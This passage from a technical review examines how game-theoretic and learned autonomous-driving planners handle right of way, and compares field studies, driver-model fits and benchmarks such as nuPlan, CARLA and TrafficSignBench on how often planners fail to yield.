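Torkel Bjørnskau, a researcher at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, analysed a case of this kind in 2017. Norwegian cyclists may ride on pavements, and there is normally a zebra crossing where a pavement or path meets the road. Drivers must give way to pedestrians there, but cyclists must give way to drivers. A cyclist who gets off and walks becomes a pedestrian, so the driver must then give way.

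| | Driver continues | Driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist waits** | The rules prescribe this. The cyclist loses a few seconds. | Both wait. |
| **Cyclist rides across** | They collide. | The driver loses a few seconds. |
| **Cyclist walks across** | They collide. | The rules prescribe this. Both lose more time. |

Bjørnskau found that neither prescribed outcome is a perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that doesn't depend on a threat nobody would carry out. This is easiest to see if the cyclist commits first. If the driver is going to give way, the cyclist has no reason to get off, because riding is quicker than walking. Waiting makes sense only if the driver would continue even with a cyclist on the crossing, and hardly any driver would. The cyclist therefore rides and the driver brakes. Bjørnskau then observed three zebra crossings, where people's behaviour matched this prediction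 rather than the rules.

Ignorance of the law could produce the same behaviour. Sagberg and Mysen (1996), in *Cyclists' and drivers' understanding of right-of-way rules for cyclists in Norway*, showed about 600 road users sketches of a bicycle and a car and asked which should yield. Many did not know that cyclists had to yield when crossing. If a cyclist and a driver both believe that the cyclist has priority, they will behave as Bjørnskau observed even if neither reasons strategically.

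Whatever the explanation, an ego vehicle approaching such a crossing should expect the cyclist to ride out, and it can lawfully give way.

In *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023) argue that a game called Leader, whose payoffs have the same order as those in Go and Yield, suits most small encounters on the road. They consider the better-known game of Chicken less realistic because its players would rather both yield than yield alone, even though two drivers who both yield still have to sort out who goes. They also note that an asymmetry, such as one road carrying more traffic than the other, can lead people to yield in ways that conflict with the formal rules.

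Leader, however, has an equilibrium for each order of passage, so it can fit almost any custom after the fact. Drivers in Norway gave way to cyclists who should have waited, while drivers in London often fail to give way to pedestrians who should go first. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) cites an observational study in which only 31% of drivers turning from a main road into a side road complied with Rule H2, a new rule on pedestrian priority. Both customs are equilibria of the same game. To predict which one will develop, a modeller also needs other information, such as who commits first or what people believe the rule is.

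In *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, Mohammadi, Kalantari and colleagues studied recorded encounters and found that professional drivers were less likely to yield to cyclists than non-professional drivers. Game-theoretic models that allow for imperfect reasoning predicted the cyclists' crossing decisions better than logit models, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no choices.

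### Checking drivers against written rules

Esterle and colleagues used their formulas for German traffic rules to check how people drove at two merging sites, one in Germany and one in China.

| Rule | Violations in Germany | Violations in China |
|---|---|---|
| Zipper merge | About 1% of vehicles | Over 2% of vehicles |
| Safe distance to the car ahead | About 8% of the time | About 4% of the time |
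| Safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes | Roughly a quarter of lane changes | Roughly a quarter of lane changes |

The zipper merge is the only one of these rules about whose turn it is, and drivers broke it least often. The percentages seem to cover all vehicles, including those that never had anyone to let in, so the violation rate among drivers who did is probably higher. Even so, people seem to break the rule far less often than the planners that ignored it in Esterle's later simulations.

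The safe-distance figures depend heavily on the formula. Esterle and colleagues allowed for a reaction time of one second and found many more violations than an earlier study that left reaction time out, though the drivers in the two studies may have been equally careful. A formula that classes nearly everyone as breaking the law is probably wrong, and the team used the recordings partly to catch such errors.

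All these figures come from merging sites, so they don't reveal how often drivers respect right of way at an intersection.

### Who changes speed first?

Modellers also disagree about whether drivers decide at the same time, as in most Nash games, or one after another, as in leader-follower games. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in the timing of speed changes. They extracted 11,879 interactions from six traffic datasets covering highways, intersections, roundabouts and city streets.

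Li and colleagues estimated the speed each car would have had if its driver had followed the lane and slowed only for bends and stop lines. A change of behaviour begins when the car's actual speed differs from this estimate by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They call an interaction concurrent if all the changes in it begin within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential if the cars change one after the other.

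Depending on the dataset and the type of interaction, 34 to 59% of interactions were concurrent and 34 to 55% were sequential. In most of the others, only one car changed speed. The results below cover the roughly one-fifth of interactions in which cars came from different directions and their paths crossed or converged.

| Dataset | Interactions | Concurrent | Sequential | Sequential with a stable order |
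|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 436 | 44% | 49% | 87% |
| inD (German intersections) | 121 | 46% | 50% | 85% |
| rounD (German roundabouts) | 906 | 34% | 53% | 96% |
| Waymo | 491 | 52% | 41% | 83% |
| nuPlan | 316 | 55% | 34% | 89% |

Roundabouts have the lowest share of concurrent changes and the most stable order. This may be because entering drivers usually have to yield to cars already in the roundabout, but the study did not record who had the right of way, so it can't confirm this.

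Across all types of interaction, the order was stable in at least 80% of sequential cases. This is a loose definition of "stable", since it allows the order to reverse once, and the typical interaction lasted only two to three and a half seconds, which left little time for a second reversal.

Li and colleagues then looked for responses, meaning a new change in one car's speed within two seconds of a change in the other's. They found a response in about 41% of the pairs they could assess. In the remaining 59%, the second car was already changing speed before the first one did. The calculation leaves out cases with no response at all, so the 59% is not the share of cases in which drivers ignored each other.

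The calculation also appears to count each pair in both directions. If A slows down and B then responds, the pair counts once as a response (A to B) and once as a case in which A was already changing speed (B to A). Traffic in which one car always led and the other always followed would therefore score only 50%. The six datasets scored between 27 and 48%, which is weak evidence that following is rare.

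About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is quick for a driver who has to notice another car slow down, decide what to do and move a foot to the brake. When Khakpour and colleagues fitted their differential game to drivers in Washington, the median delay in perceiving others was 1.31 seconds. Many of the fast responses were therefore probably not reactions to the other car's change of speed. The drivers may have anticipated each other, or both may have reacted to something else.

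We can't tell these possibilities apart from timing alone. Two drivers who change speed together may each be playing an equilibrium strategy, or they may both have seen the light turn green. A stable order may come from a leader-follower game or from a yield sign that both drivers obey. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish what drivers know or want, how they decide, or whether they reach an equilibrium. But neither pattern dominates, which is evidence against models that assume the same order of decisions in every encounter.

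### Does a game predict drivers better than other models?

A model could get the timing of decisions wrong and still predict where cars go. Khakpour and colleagues tested this with their recordings from four Washington intersections. They first fitted ten parameters for each driver to minimise the difference between the computed equilibrium and the driver's actual path. The average position error was 1.00 metre for the 819 vehicles used in this calibration. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules for following and giving way, had an average error of 1.46 metres after the same kind of calibration.

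The model had ten adjustable parameters for each vehicle and was given the vehicle's final position, which makes an error of one metre less impressive. The harder test used 96 vehicles that were left out of the calibration. Each received average parameters for its type of manoeuvre and intersection. In one version the models were given each vehicle's final position, and in the other only its route.

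Khakpour and colleagues compared the game with SUMO, with a driver model that uses inverse reinforcement learning, and with two variants of their own model. In the independent variant, each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others, much like a predict-first planner. In the cooperative variant, the drivers jointly minimise their total cost. The last column below comes from a separate cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly set aside a tenth of the calibration cases and predicted them from the rest.

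| Model | Error with final position known | Error with only the route known | Extra error compared with the game, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 4.33 m | 7.42 m | |
| Independent variant | 4.41 m | 7.79 m | 0.33 m |
| Cooperative variant | 4.09 m | 7.91 m | 0.32 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4.16 m | 8.03 m | 0.93 m |
| SUMO | 4.10 m | 11.69 m | 3.61 m |

When the models were given the final position, their position errors did not differ statistically significantly. When they were given only the route, as in a traffic simulator, the game-theoretic model performed best.

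The comparison with the independent variant is the most informative, because the two models differ only in whether drivers anticipate each other's responses. Including anticipation reduced the error by about 4%. The reduction was larger for vehicles with another vehicle close enough to matter (0.47 metres) than for the rest (0.07 metres), as expected if anticipation is the cause. Drivers seem to take each other's responses into account, but a model that ignores this loses little accuracy on average.

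For a planner, the order in which vehicles pass matters more than their exact positions. About 90% of the squared error in the game's predictions lay along the vehicle's path, so the model mostly placed cars in the correct lane at the wrong time. The recorded vehicles averaged 3.2 metres per second, and at that speed an error of 7.42 metres is a difference of more than two seconds, which is enough to change who goes first.

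The team checked the order directly in eight pairs of vehicles, this time giving the model their final positions. The model got seven right. Guessing would get at least seven right only about 4% of the time, but a simple rule such as "the closer car goes first" might do as well as the model.

Three of the four intersections have traffic lights, and 703 of the 819 vehicles were at these three. The recordings do not include what the lights were showing, so Khakpour and colleagues inferred the permitted movements from the recordings and gave them to every model. We therefore cannot tell from this test whether drivers, or the model, obey signals. The missing signal data also explain part of the timing error.

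### Equilibrium with mistakes

Sarkar (2022), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, points out that people in traffic rarely choose the action that a model calls optimal. Behavioural game theory handles this by letting players make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. A common formula gives action a the probability

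P(a) = e<sup>−λΔ(a)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>−λΔ(b)</sup>,

where Δ(a) is how much worse the action is than the best one, the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ is the driver's precision. With λ at zero, drivers choose at random. As λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, compared 25 models of this kind on drone recordings of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection in Waterloo. In each model, drivers choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and then a trajectory to carry it out. Some models assume that drivers consider only their own best or worst case. Some add drivers who respond to such drivers, as in a level-k model. The rest assume a Nash equilibrium with mistakes.

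The Nash models generally fitted best. In one of the two best versions, drivers made small mistakes, judged by the model's payoffs, but hardly ever large ones. Their precision averaged about 191, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. With two actions to choose from, a driver that precise would pick one whose payoff was 0.01 below the best about 13% of the time, and one whose payoff was 0.05 below the best less than once in 10,000 choices.

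This success depends on which trajectories the model assumes drivers consider for each other. The best versions assume that a driver considers both a typical trajectory and the most extreme ones for each manoeuvre of another car. When Sarkar and Czarnecki included only the typical trajectory, the Nash model predicted new data worse than any of the other models. A planner without the computing time to consider several trajectories would do better to assume that drivers don't reason about each other at all.

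The Nash model can also understate drivers' mistakes when a game has more than one equilibrium, because it measures each mistake against whichever equilibrium makes it smallest. In Go and Yield, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to the other, so neither counts as a mistake, and the formula gives each a probability of one half. Even if both drivers went and crashed, neither would have made a mistake by this measure. A good fit can therefore show that drivers choose reasonable actions, but not that they agree on who goes first.

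Much of the traffic law in these models is built in rather than produced by the equilibrium. Software rules determine which manoeuvres a driver can choose, including waiting at a red light or for a vehicle with the right of way. The payoff also penalises drivers who don't wait for a pedestrian with the right of way. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weight of that penalty by hand, at twice the weight on progress.

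### Few social dilemmas in lane changes

Other researchers have estimated payoffs from recordings to find out what kind of game drivers are playing. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars. An algorithm sorted the drivers changing lanes into two groups by how abruptly they moved, and the drivers behind them in the new lane into two groups by how they changed speed. The team labelled the gentler drivers "cooperative" and the others "defective", then estimated payoffs that would explain these choices if drivers sometimes make mistakes.

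By this measure, Waymo's cars were more cooperative than human drivers. When changing lanes, 69% of them fell into the cooperative group, compared with 58% of human-driven cars. When another car moved in ahead of them, the figures were 33% and 26%.

The team then looked for social dilemmas, in which both drivers do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but greed or fear tempts at least one of them not to cooperate. Only about 4% of lane changes were a dilemma for the driver changing lanes, and about 11% for the driver behind. Chicken, one type of social dilemma, was particularly rare.

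Drivers may still often have conflicting interests, because the definition of a social dilemma excludes disputes over who goes first, the conflict that matters most at an intersection. In a social dilemma, a player must do better when both cooperate than when it cooperates alone. In Go and Yield, where yielding is the cooperative choice, a car loses 4 if both yield and only 2 if it yields alone. The game is therefore not a social dilemma, and neither is any other version of Leader.

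Chung and colleagues also studied only completed lane changes. This leaves out encounters in which the driver behind closed the gap and the other driver gave up, where interests clash most. The drivers behind who were labelled "cooperative" slowed by an average of 5 metres per second, but some of them may have slowed for a queue or a red light rather than to let the other driver in. The team presents the study as a demonstration of a method and warns that the recordings contain inaccuracies.

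### The same driving, different explanations

A problem for all these models is that different combinations of aims and reasoning can produce the same behaviour. In an example from *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023), a driver wants to turn right while another car approaches and speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress.

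Suppose the driver waits. If w is the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on progress, waiting is the better choice when

0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w),

which holds for any w above about 0.39. The observation therefore rules out drivers who care mostly about progress, but can't distinguish one who gives safety a weight of 0.4 from one who cares about nothing else.

Instead of weighing safety against progress, the driver may judge an action by its safety until it is safe enough, and then by its progress. Sarkar and colleagues also consider this rule, which resembles the ranked aims with thresholds in Esterle's planner. Any safety threshold of −0.9 or higher would explain the same wait. So would a mistake by a driver who preferred to turn. Sarkar and colleagues warn that a model that allows for mistakes can explain away any behaviour, however wrong its payoffs are.

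The driver may also have waited because the other car had the right of way. A model that includes only safety and progress as aims cannot represent that motive, so it will treat a law-abiding driver as one who is strongly concerned about safety. It would then predict that the same driver will be cautious even when they have the right of way and intend to use it.

More observations help narrow the range, but only if they include the kind of encounter in which the weight matters. On three datasets, Sarkar and colleagues found that estimating the weights from recordings improved predictions significantly, whichever model of reasoning they used. They also developed a way to predict the weights from features of the situation, such as a car's speed.

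Khakpour and colleagues ran into this limit with the weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic. They tried nine values, from 10 to 1,000, for 55 drivers who had such traffic nearby. For 71% of these drivers, neither raising nor lowering the weight made the fit noticeably worse. The conflict penalty matters mainly when the predicted separation is below about 3 metres, and the median separation in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres.

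The fitted weight was about three times as high for drivers going straight at the intersection without traffic lights as for those at the signals. This difference may mean nothing, because the recordings barely constrain the weight and the groups were small, so it isn't good evidence that people take more care without lights.

### What the missing weight does in a near miss

Khakpour and colleagues tested how much the weight matters by building 93 tight conflicts from 12 recorded pairs of vehicles. They shifted one vehicle in each pair so that the two would reach the conflict point within 2 seconds of each other if neither reacted. The game then controlled both vehicles, replanning every half second.

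| Weight on avoiding conflicts | Runs with a collision | Median smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −0.15 m (overlap) |
| 100 | 43% | 0.39 m |
| 316 | 28% | 0.93 m |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m |
| 1,000, with a stiffer barrier and a higher steering weight | 0% | 2.18 m |

With the higher weight, the cars adjusted earlier and braked more gently. The remaining collisions happened because the original penalty for contact had an upper limit, so a car close to touching another could score better by taking the penalty than by braking. The stiffer barrier prevented this. In the hardest case, one vehicle braked at the model's limit of 6 metres per second squared.

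Raising the conflict and steering weights also slightly improved the predictions of ordinary driving, reducing the average error from 7.45 to 7.29 metres in cross-validation. Two versions of the model can therefore predict ordinary driving almost equally well, even though one crashes in nearly half of near misses and the other in about one in eight.

Khakpour and colleagues recommend choosing such weights to meet safety and comfort targets when recordings can't determine them. They also recommend collecting recordings with closer conflicts. Choosing a weight to meet safety targets is reasonable for a traffic simulator, where constant crashes would be unrealistic. It is riskier in a planner's model of the driver across the intersection, because a weight that produces no collisions describes a driver who always brakes in time.

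## How often do these planners break a rule or fail to yield in tests?

Khakpour and colleagues counted collisions in their near-miss simulations, not rule violations. Most tests of game-theoretic planners likewise report collisions, deadlocks, delay or an overall benchmark score rather than violations. A planner can do well on all of these measures while regularly going when another road user has the right of way.

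Suppose an autonomous vehicle faces a yield sign in 100 test runs. In 40 of them, nobody is coming along the main road. In the other 60, it waits 54 times and pulls out 6 times, and each time it pulls out, the main-road driver brakes. There are no collisions or deadlocks, and the average delay is lower than for a planner that always waits. But the vehicle fails to yield in 6 of the 60 runs when another car is coming, a violation rate of 10%. Dividing by all 100 runs would understate this rate as 6%.

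To calculate how often a car fails to yield, a tester has to find the encounters in which it had a duty to yield and decide whether it did. This is harder than detecting a collision. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report that they have no general algorithm for determining whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line, so they judged their test runs by eye.

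A violation rate alone can also mislead, because a car that never enters the intersection breaks no rules there. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a run as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

### What the standard benchmarks score

Many researchers compare planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. It is a closed-loop test, so the planner's actions change what happens next. Its overall score combines several components, which *Shift & Drift* (2026) and *Driving is a Game* list between them:

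- avoiding collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault
- keeping enough time to a possible collision
- staying on the drivable area
- driving in the correct direction
- keeping to the speed limit
- making progress compared with the human driver in the recording
- comfort

Three of the score's components cover traffic rules on staying in the drivable area, driving in the correct direction and obeying the speed limit. None covers yielding, so a planner that takes another road user's turn loses points only if that leads to something else, such as a collision or a near miss.

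The nuPlan score also omits red-light violations. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that running a red light can even be an advantage in nuPlan, because the score rewards progress and penalises hard braking. *GRID-Planner* (October 2026), which tests a planner on nuPlan, measures rule-keeping by deviation from the lane. It still doesn't evaluate red-light violations separately, because the software could extract only limited information about the state of the lights.

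The simulated traffic also affects whether a failure to yield causes a collision. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, other vehicles replay their recorded movements and won't brake for a car that pulls out. In the reactive mode, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The same unlawful merge could therefore cause a crash in non-reactive mode but not in reactive mode.

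Other benchmarks cover different rules.

| Benchmark | Traffic rules scored | Does failing to yield count? |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Drivable area, direction, speed limit | Only through its consequences |
| interPlan, 80 harder scenes built on nuPlan | Much the same as nuPlan | Only through its consequences |
| Waymax, based on Waymo's recordings | Staying on the road | Only through a collision |
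| CARLA, in the three route sets that Sisask and colleagues used | Red lights, stop signs, staying on the road | Only through a collision |
| TrafficSignBench | 34 traffic signs | Yes, where a sign governs priority |

CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The same driving can score much higher or lower on a benchmark that weights these violations differently.

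### Bayesian iterative best response

*Driving is a Game* introduced a planner called Bayesian iterative best response (BIBeR) in December 2025. A rule-based generator produces 128 four-second trajectories for the ego vehicle, and a neural network forecasts five for each of the other vehicles. The game changes how much weight each trajectory gets but doesn't create new ones.

In every round, the planner multiplies a trajectory's weight w by a factor that depends on its reward R:

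w ← w · e<sup>cR</sup>.

The reward falls if the trajectory collides with or comes too close to one that another vehicle is likely to follow. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence that the game describes a given driver. The ego vehicle updates first, then the others respond, and the planner repeats this for ten rounds.

Suppose a driver is equally likely to keep their speed or brake, and the ego vehicle's plan to merge makes the driver's reward for keeping speed 1.5 lower than the reward for braking. One round then cuts the probability of keeping speed from 50% to 18% if c is 1, but only to 43% if c is 0.2.

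The planner sets c by comparing a driver's actual movements with both the game's prediction and the neural network's original forecast. If the game predicted braking but the driver keeps going, c falls and the planner gives more weight to the original forecast.

This calculation doesn't include right of way. The planner computes progress and comfort only for the ego vehicle, so the modelled drivers lose nothing by giving way, and the game tends to predict that they will make room regardless of whose turn it is. The order of updates has a similar effect. When the team let the ego vehicle update last, so that it adapted to the others, performance dropped significantly. Another driver may still have to give up a turn to avoid a crash, because the confidence estimate only protects the car against drivers who don't make room.

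The most informative comparison is with SPDM, a planner that uses the same generator for the ego vehicle's trajectories but assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed. The scores below are out of 100 and come from tests in traffic controlled by a neural network that imitates human drivers.

| Test set | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Val14: 1,118 scenes of 14 types | 88.53 | 87.36 |
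| Test14-random: randomly chosen scenes | 89.50 | 86.50 |
| Test14-hard: scenes that an earlier planner found hardest | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| interPlan: 30 lane changes | 63.40 | 70.03 |

The game helped in lane changes but slightly hurt in routine driving. In the 30 lane changes, the collision-free score rose from 93.3% to 96.7%, a difference of one scene. The share of scenes with enough time before a possible collision rose from 66.7% to 86.7%, a difference of six scenes. Comfort worsened.

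On Test14-random, BIBeR also scored between 99.6 and 100 for staying on the drivable area, driving in the correct direction and keeping to the speed limit. But these scores were just as high before the first round of the game, because the generator proposes only trajectories that satisfy these rules. The game improved progress instead, raising that score from 47 to 87 after one round.

### One left turn and a small road network

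*GTP-UDrive* (Naidja, Revilloud and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that looks for a Nash equilibrium between the ego vehicle and one other car. Each player's cost combines speed and safety, with a penalty for entering the other car's safety zone or leaving the lane, but it has no term for right of way.

The team used an automated Renault Zoe at an intersection without signals in Versailles, but their real-road comparison covers only the shape of a turn. They compared the paths of ten left turns driven by one person with a path generated by the planner, and they describe this as an initial validation.

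The planner's interactions with another car were simulated. In both simulated cases, the ego vehicle turned left across the path of an oncoming human-driven car. When the two cars entered at the same time, the planner found paths that let both cross without stopping. When the oncoming car entered earlier, the planner found no safe path, and the ego vehicle stopped for about three seconds to let it through.

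The law usually requires the driver turning left to give way in both cases. In the first, the planner broke this rule if the oncoming driver had to change course or speed, but the team did not assess that. In the second, the planner waited because it had no safe alternative, not because the law required it to.

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* reports much larger tests of two controllers. The team modelled part of Los Angeles, with a four-way intersection, a roundabout and two T intersections, and filled it with level-k drivers who were either all cautious (level 1), all aggressive (level 2) or a random mixture. The team ran each combination of controller, traffic type and number of vehicles 2,000 times.

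The adaptive controller estimates each driver's level and plans its best response. The "rule-based" controller, which contains no traffic rules, speeds up unless another car whose path crosses its own is within 14 metres. In that case, it picks the acceleration that keeps it farthest from that car.

The team counted collisions and deadlocks (runs in which the car failed to get through within 300 seconds). The adaptive controller did better overall. As traffic became denser, the rule-based controller's collision rate rose and then fell. It fell because the car was constantly yielding, which also sharply raised the deadlock rate.

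The team then tuned the 14-metre threshold, using an index that rewarded speed and deducted 10 for a collision and 5 for a deadlock. Thresholds between 11.5 and 13 metres worked well in all three kinds of traffic. Among cautious drivers, thresholds of 6 to 7.5 metres also scored well, because these drivers almost always gave way to a car that pushed ahead. The index did not account for whose turn it was, so tuning a controller this way could produce a car that scores very well while routinely taking other drivers' turns.

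Yielding unnecessarily can also cause a collision. In one run, the rule-based car stopped inside the roundabout for a car on its right, even though the gap was still large. An aggressive driver on its left expected it to continue and hit it.

### Learning to drive among copies of oneself

A planner can also learn to interact through self-play instead of solving a game at every step. In self-play, copies of the same software drive among one another, and each learns to increase its own reward. Apple trained a driving network this way in its Gigaflow simulator, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and without any recordings of human driving.

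Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reward each simulated road user for reaching its goal and keeping to the centre of its lane, and penalise collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. They describe no reward for yielding. The weights vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously and others are likely to run lights. The weights can also be changed after training, and lowering the one for red lights makes the car more likely to run them. The network therefore trades off obeying red lights against its other rewards and penalties.

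Gigaflow rarely collided in tests. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and the team attributes all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. It had 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the team judged that five of these were avoidable and the car's fault. In a separate simulation, the same network controlled every car, with settings that put safety first. Those cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or driving off the road).

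The best evidence on rule-keeping comes from CARLA. Sisask and colleagues list Gigaflow's results beside those of a network they trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their table has no unit, but violations in CARLA are usually reported per kilometre.

| Route set | Red lights, Gigaflow | Red lights, Tartu | Stop signs, Gigaflow | Stop signs, Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
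| LAV | 0.00 | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 |
| Longest6 | 0.04 | 2.82 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

Self-play can therefore produce a car that almost always stops at red lights and stop signs, but it doesn't reliably produce one. The Tartu network is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and was trained on a different map. Sisask and colleagues also did not penalise crossing a stop line, because most stop lines in Tartu belong to yield signs, where a driver need not stop if nobody is coming.

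In recordings of 110 red-light violations, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line in about 84% of cases. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the intersection. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. This avoided the training penalty for crossing a red stop line, because the line covered only the car's own lane.

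Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the car did not need to interact with any other vehicle. In another 24%, the car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Counting stop-sign violations is therefore a poor way to measure failures to yield.

### Who yielded in Tartu?

Sisask and colleagues tested yielding in 63 encounters they constructed at intersections and roundabouts. In each, one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, and the two would have collided if both had kept their speed.

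There were no collisions, but in 59% of the 63 encounters the main-road car gave way and the car with the duty to yield went first, violating the rule. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is wide, at about 47 to 71%, and includes the 50% expected if the order were random.

The team repeated the encounters with the stop lines hidden from both cars, and which car yielded changed in only one of them. The network seems to have learned to decide which car goes first without using the stop lines. This is the clearest measured example of a planner that avoids collisions without obeying the law.

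At crosswalks, the same network stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a failure rate of 15%. The failure rate would be much higher under a law that required drivers to wait until the pedestrian had left the crosswalk.

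### Testing obedience to traffic signs

The largest of these tests of rule-keeping is TrafficSignBench, which Smirnova and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 5,800 scenes, 200 for each of 29 types. Six of the types, or 1,200 scenes per planner, concern priority at intersections, roundabouts and crosswalks. The simulator releases a line of cars on the main road just as the ego vehicle arrives, so the ego vehicle can't avoid the duty to yield by luck.

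None of the 17 planners solves a game. Eight are standard planners with no information about the signs. Another eight are versions of these in which software forces the planner to obey the signs, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last is the standard planner PlanT-2 with further training on examples of lawful driving.

| Planners | Priority scenes in which the car obeyed and arrived |
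|---|---|
| Eight standard planners | 2.0 to 18.6% |
| PlanT-2 after further training | 57.2% |
| Eight versions forced to obey | 68.2 to 82.6% |

The standard planners scored low partly because they had no information about the signs, so their scores are not a fair estimate of how a finished car would behave. The scores are more useful for finding what other measures miss. For example, IDM and CaRL each collided in 21.0% of all scenes, and CaRL reached its destination more often, but CaRL succeeded in only 2.0% of priority scenes, compared with 14.6% for IDM.

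Across nine planners, those with fewer collisions tended to score better on priority (rank correlation −0.77). Some of this correlation comes from how the measure is defined, because a car that crashes usually doesn't arrive.

After further training, PlanT-2 broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of all scenes. Most of its other failures came from not reaching the destination. But it broke the rule in about 19% of scenes at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it had to respond to other people. It was much worse at yielding than at obeying a speed limit.

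Smirnova and colleagues also removed the information that identified each sign. In a subset of 120 priority scenes, compliance fell from 71.4% to 18.5%, so this car used the signs, unlike the one in Tartu. But the 71.4% is hard to reconcile with the main results, because at that rate the 1,200 priority scenes would contain about 343 violations, and the team reports only 198 across all 5,800 scenes.

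The benchmark covers only rules that come from signs. Priority to the right at an uncontrolled intersection is therefore outside its scope.

### Four planners that don't use a game

Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025), in *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, tested software that advises a driver to stop, yield or go. They ran four planners through the same 60 simulated scenes at a four-way intersection, with up to three other vehicles and occasional pedestrians. About a third of the scenes were deliberately difficult, with more vehicles arriving at the same time and more drivers running stop signs.

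One planner, a finite state machine, applies traffic law step by step. It gives way to pedestrians, then to earlier arrivals, then, in a tie, to the car on the right, and it checks for conflicts with left turns. The other three (QMDP, POMCP and DESPOT) assign probabilities to things they can't observe exactly, such as who arrived first. They treat other drivers' behaviour as partly random, not as the choices of players in a game.

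| Planner | Correct advice | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state machine | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| QMDP | 78.3% | 93.3% |
| POMCP | 73.8% | 98.9% |
| DESPOT | 76.7% | 93.3% |

The planner that followed the law most literally crashed most often. It had to rely on uncertain information about who arrived first, and some of the other drivers broke the rules.

"Correct advice" comes closest here to measuring rule-keeping, but incorrect advice can mean either going when the car should yield or yielding when it could go. Only the first breaks the right-of-way rule. If each scene counts as one decision, as seems likely from most of the percentages, QMDP gave the right advice in 47 scenes and avoided a collision in 56, so in at least nine scenes it gave the wrong advice without causing a crash.

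The figures for POMCP are inconsistent. A collision-free rate of 98.9% is impossible with 60 runs, since one collision would give 98.3%, and the paper's text puts the rate at about 97.5%. The planner may have run each scene more than once.

### The evidence side by side

The table includes three studies from earlier sections. "Violations" here means failures to yield.

| Study | Rule tested | Road users | Runs | Outcome | Violations counted? |
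|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Driving is a Game* | None on yielding | Ego vehicle in simulated traffic | 1,118 routine scenes and 30 lane changes, among others | Better than SPDM in lane changes, slightly worse in routine driving | No |
| Naidja and colleagues | None, though the scene is a left turn across traffic | 2 cars | 2 simulated encounters | Crossed without stopping once, waited once | No |
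| *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* | None | Ego vehicle among level-k drivers | 2,000 per setting | Adaptive controller did better overall | No |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Red lights and stop signs, in CARLA | Ego vehicle in simulated traffic | 1,118 in nuPlan, 44,097 in Waymax, plus CARLA routes | Very few collisions or red-light violations | No |
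| Sisask and colleagues, stop lines | Yielding to the main road | 2 cars | 63 | No collisions, 59% failed to yield | Yes |
| Sisask and colleagues, crosswalks | Yielding to a pedestrian who is crossing | 1 car, 1 pedestrian | 64 | 15% failed to yield | Yes |
| Smirnova and colleagues | Priority signs | Ego vehicle with main-road traffic or pedestrians | 1,200 per planner | Best planner without forced obedience succeeded in 57% | Yes |
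| Tiwari and colleagues | Right of way at a four-way intersection | Up to 4 vehicles, plus pedestrians | 60 per planner | Correct advice in 62 to 78% | Only mixed with other errors |
| Li and colleagues (2019), leader-follower model | Order based on distance and the car on the right | 2 to 10 vehicles | 100 per combination | At least 84% got through | No |
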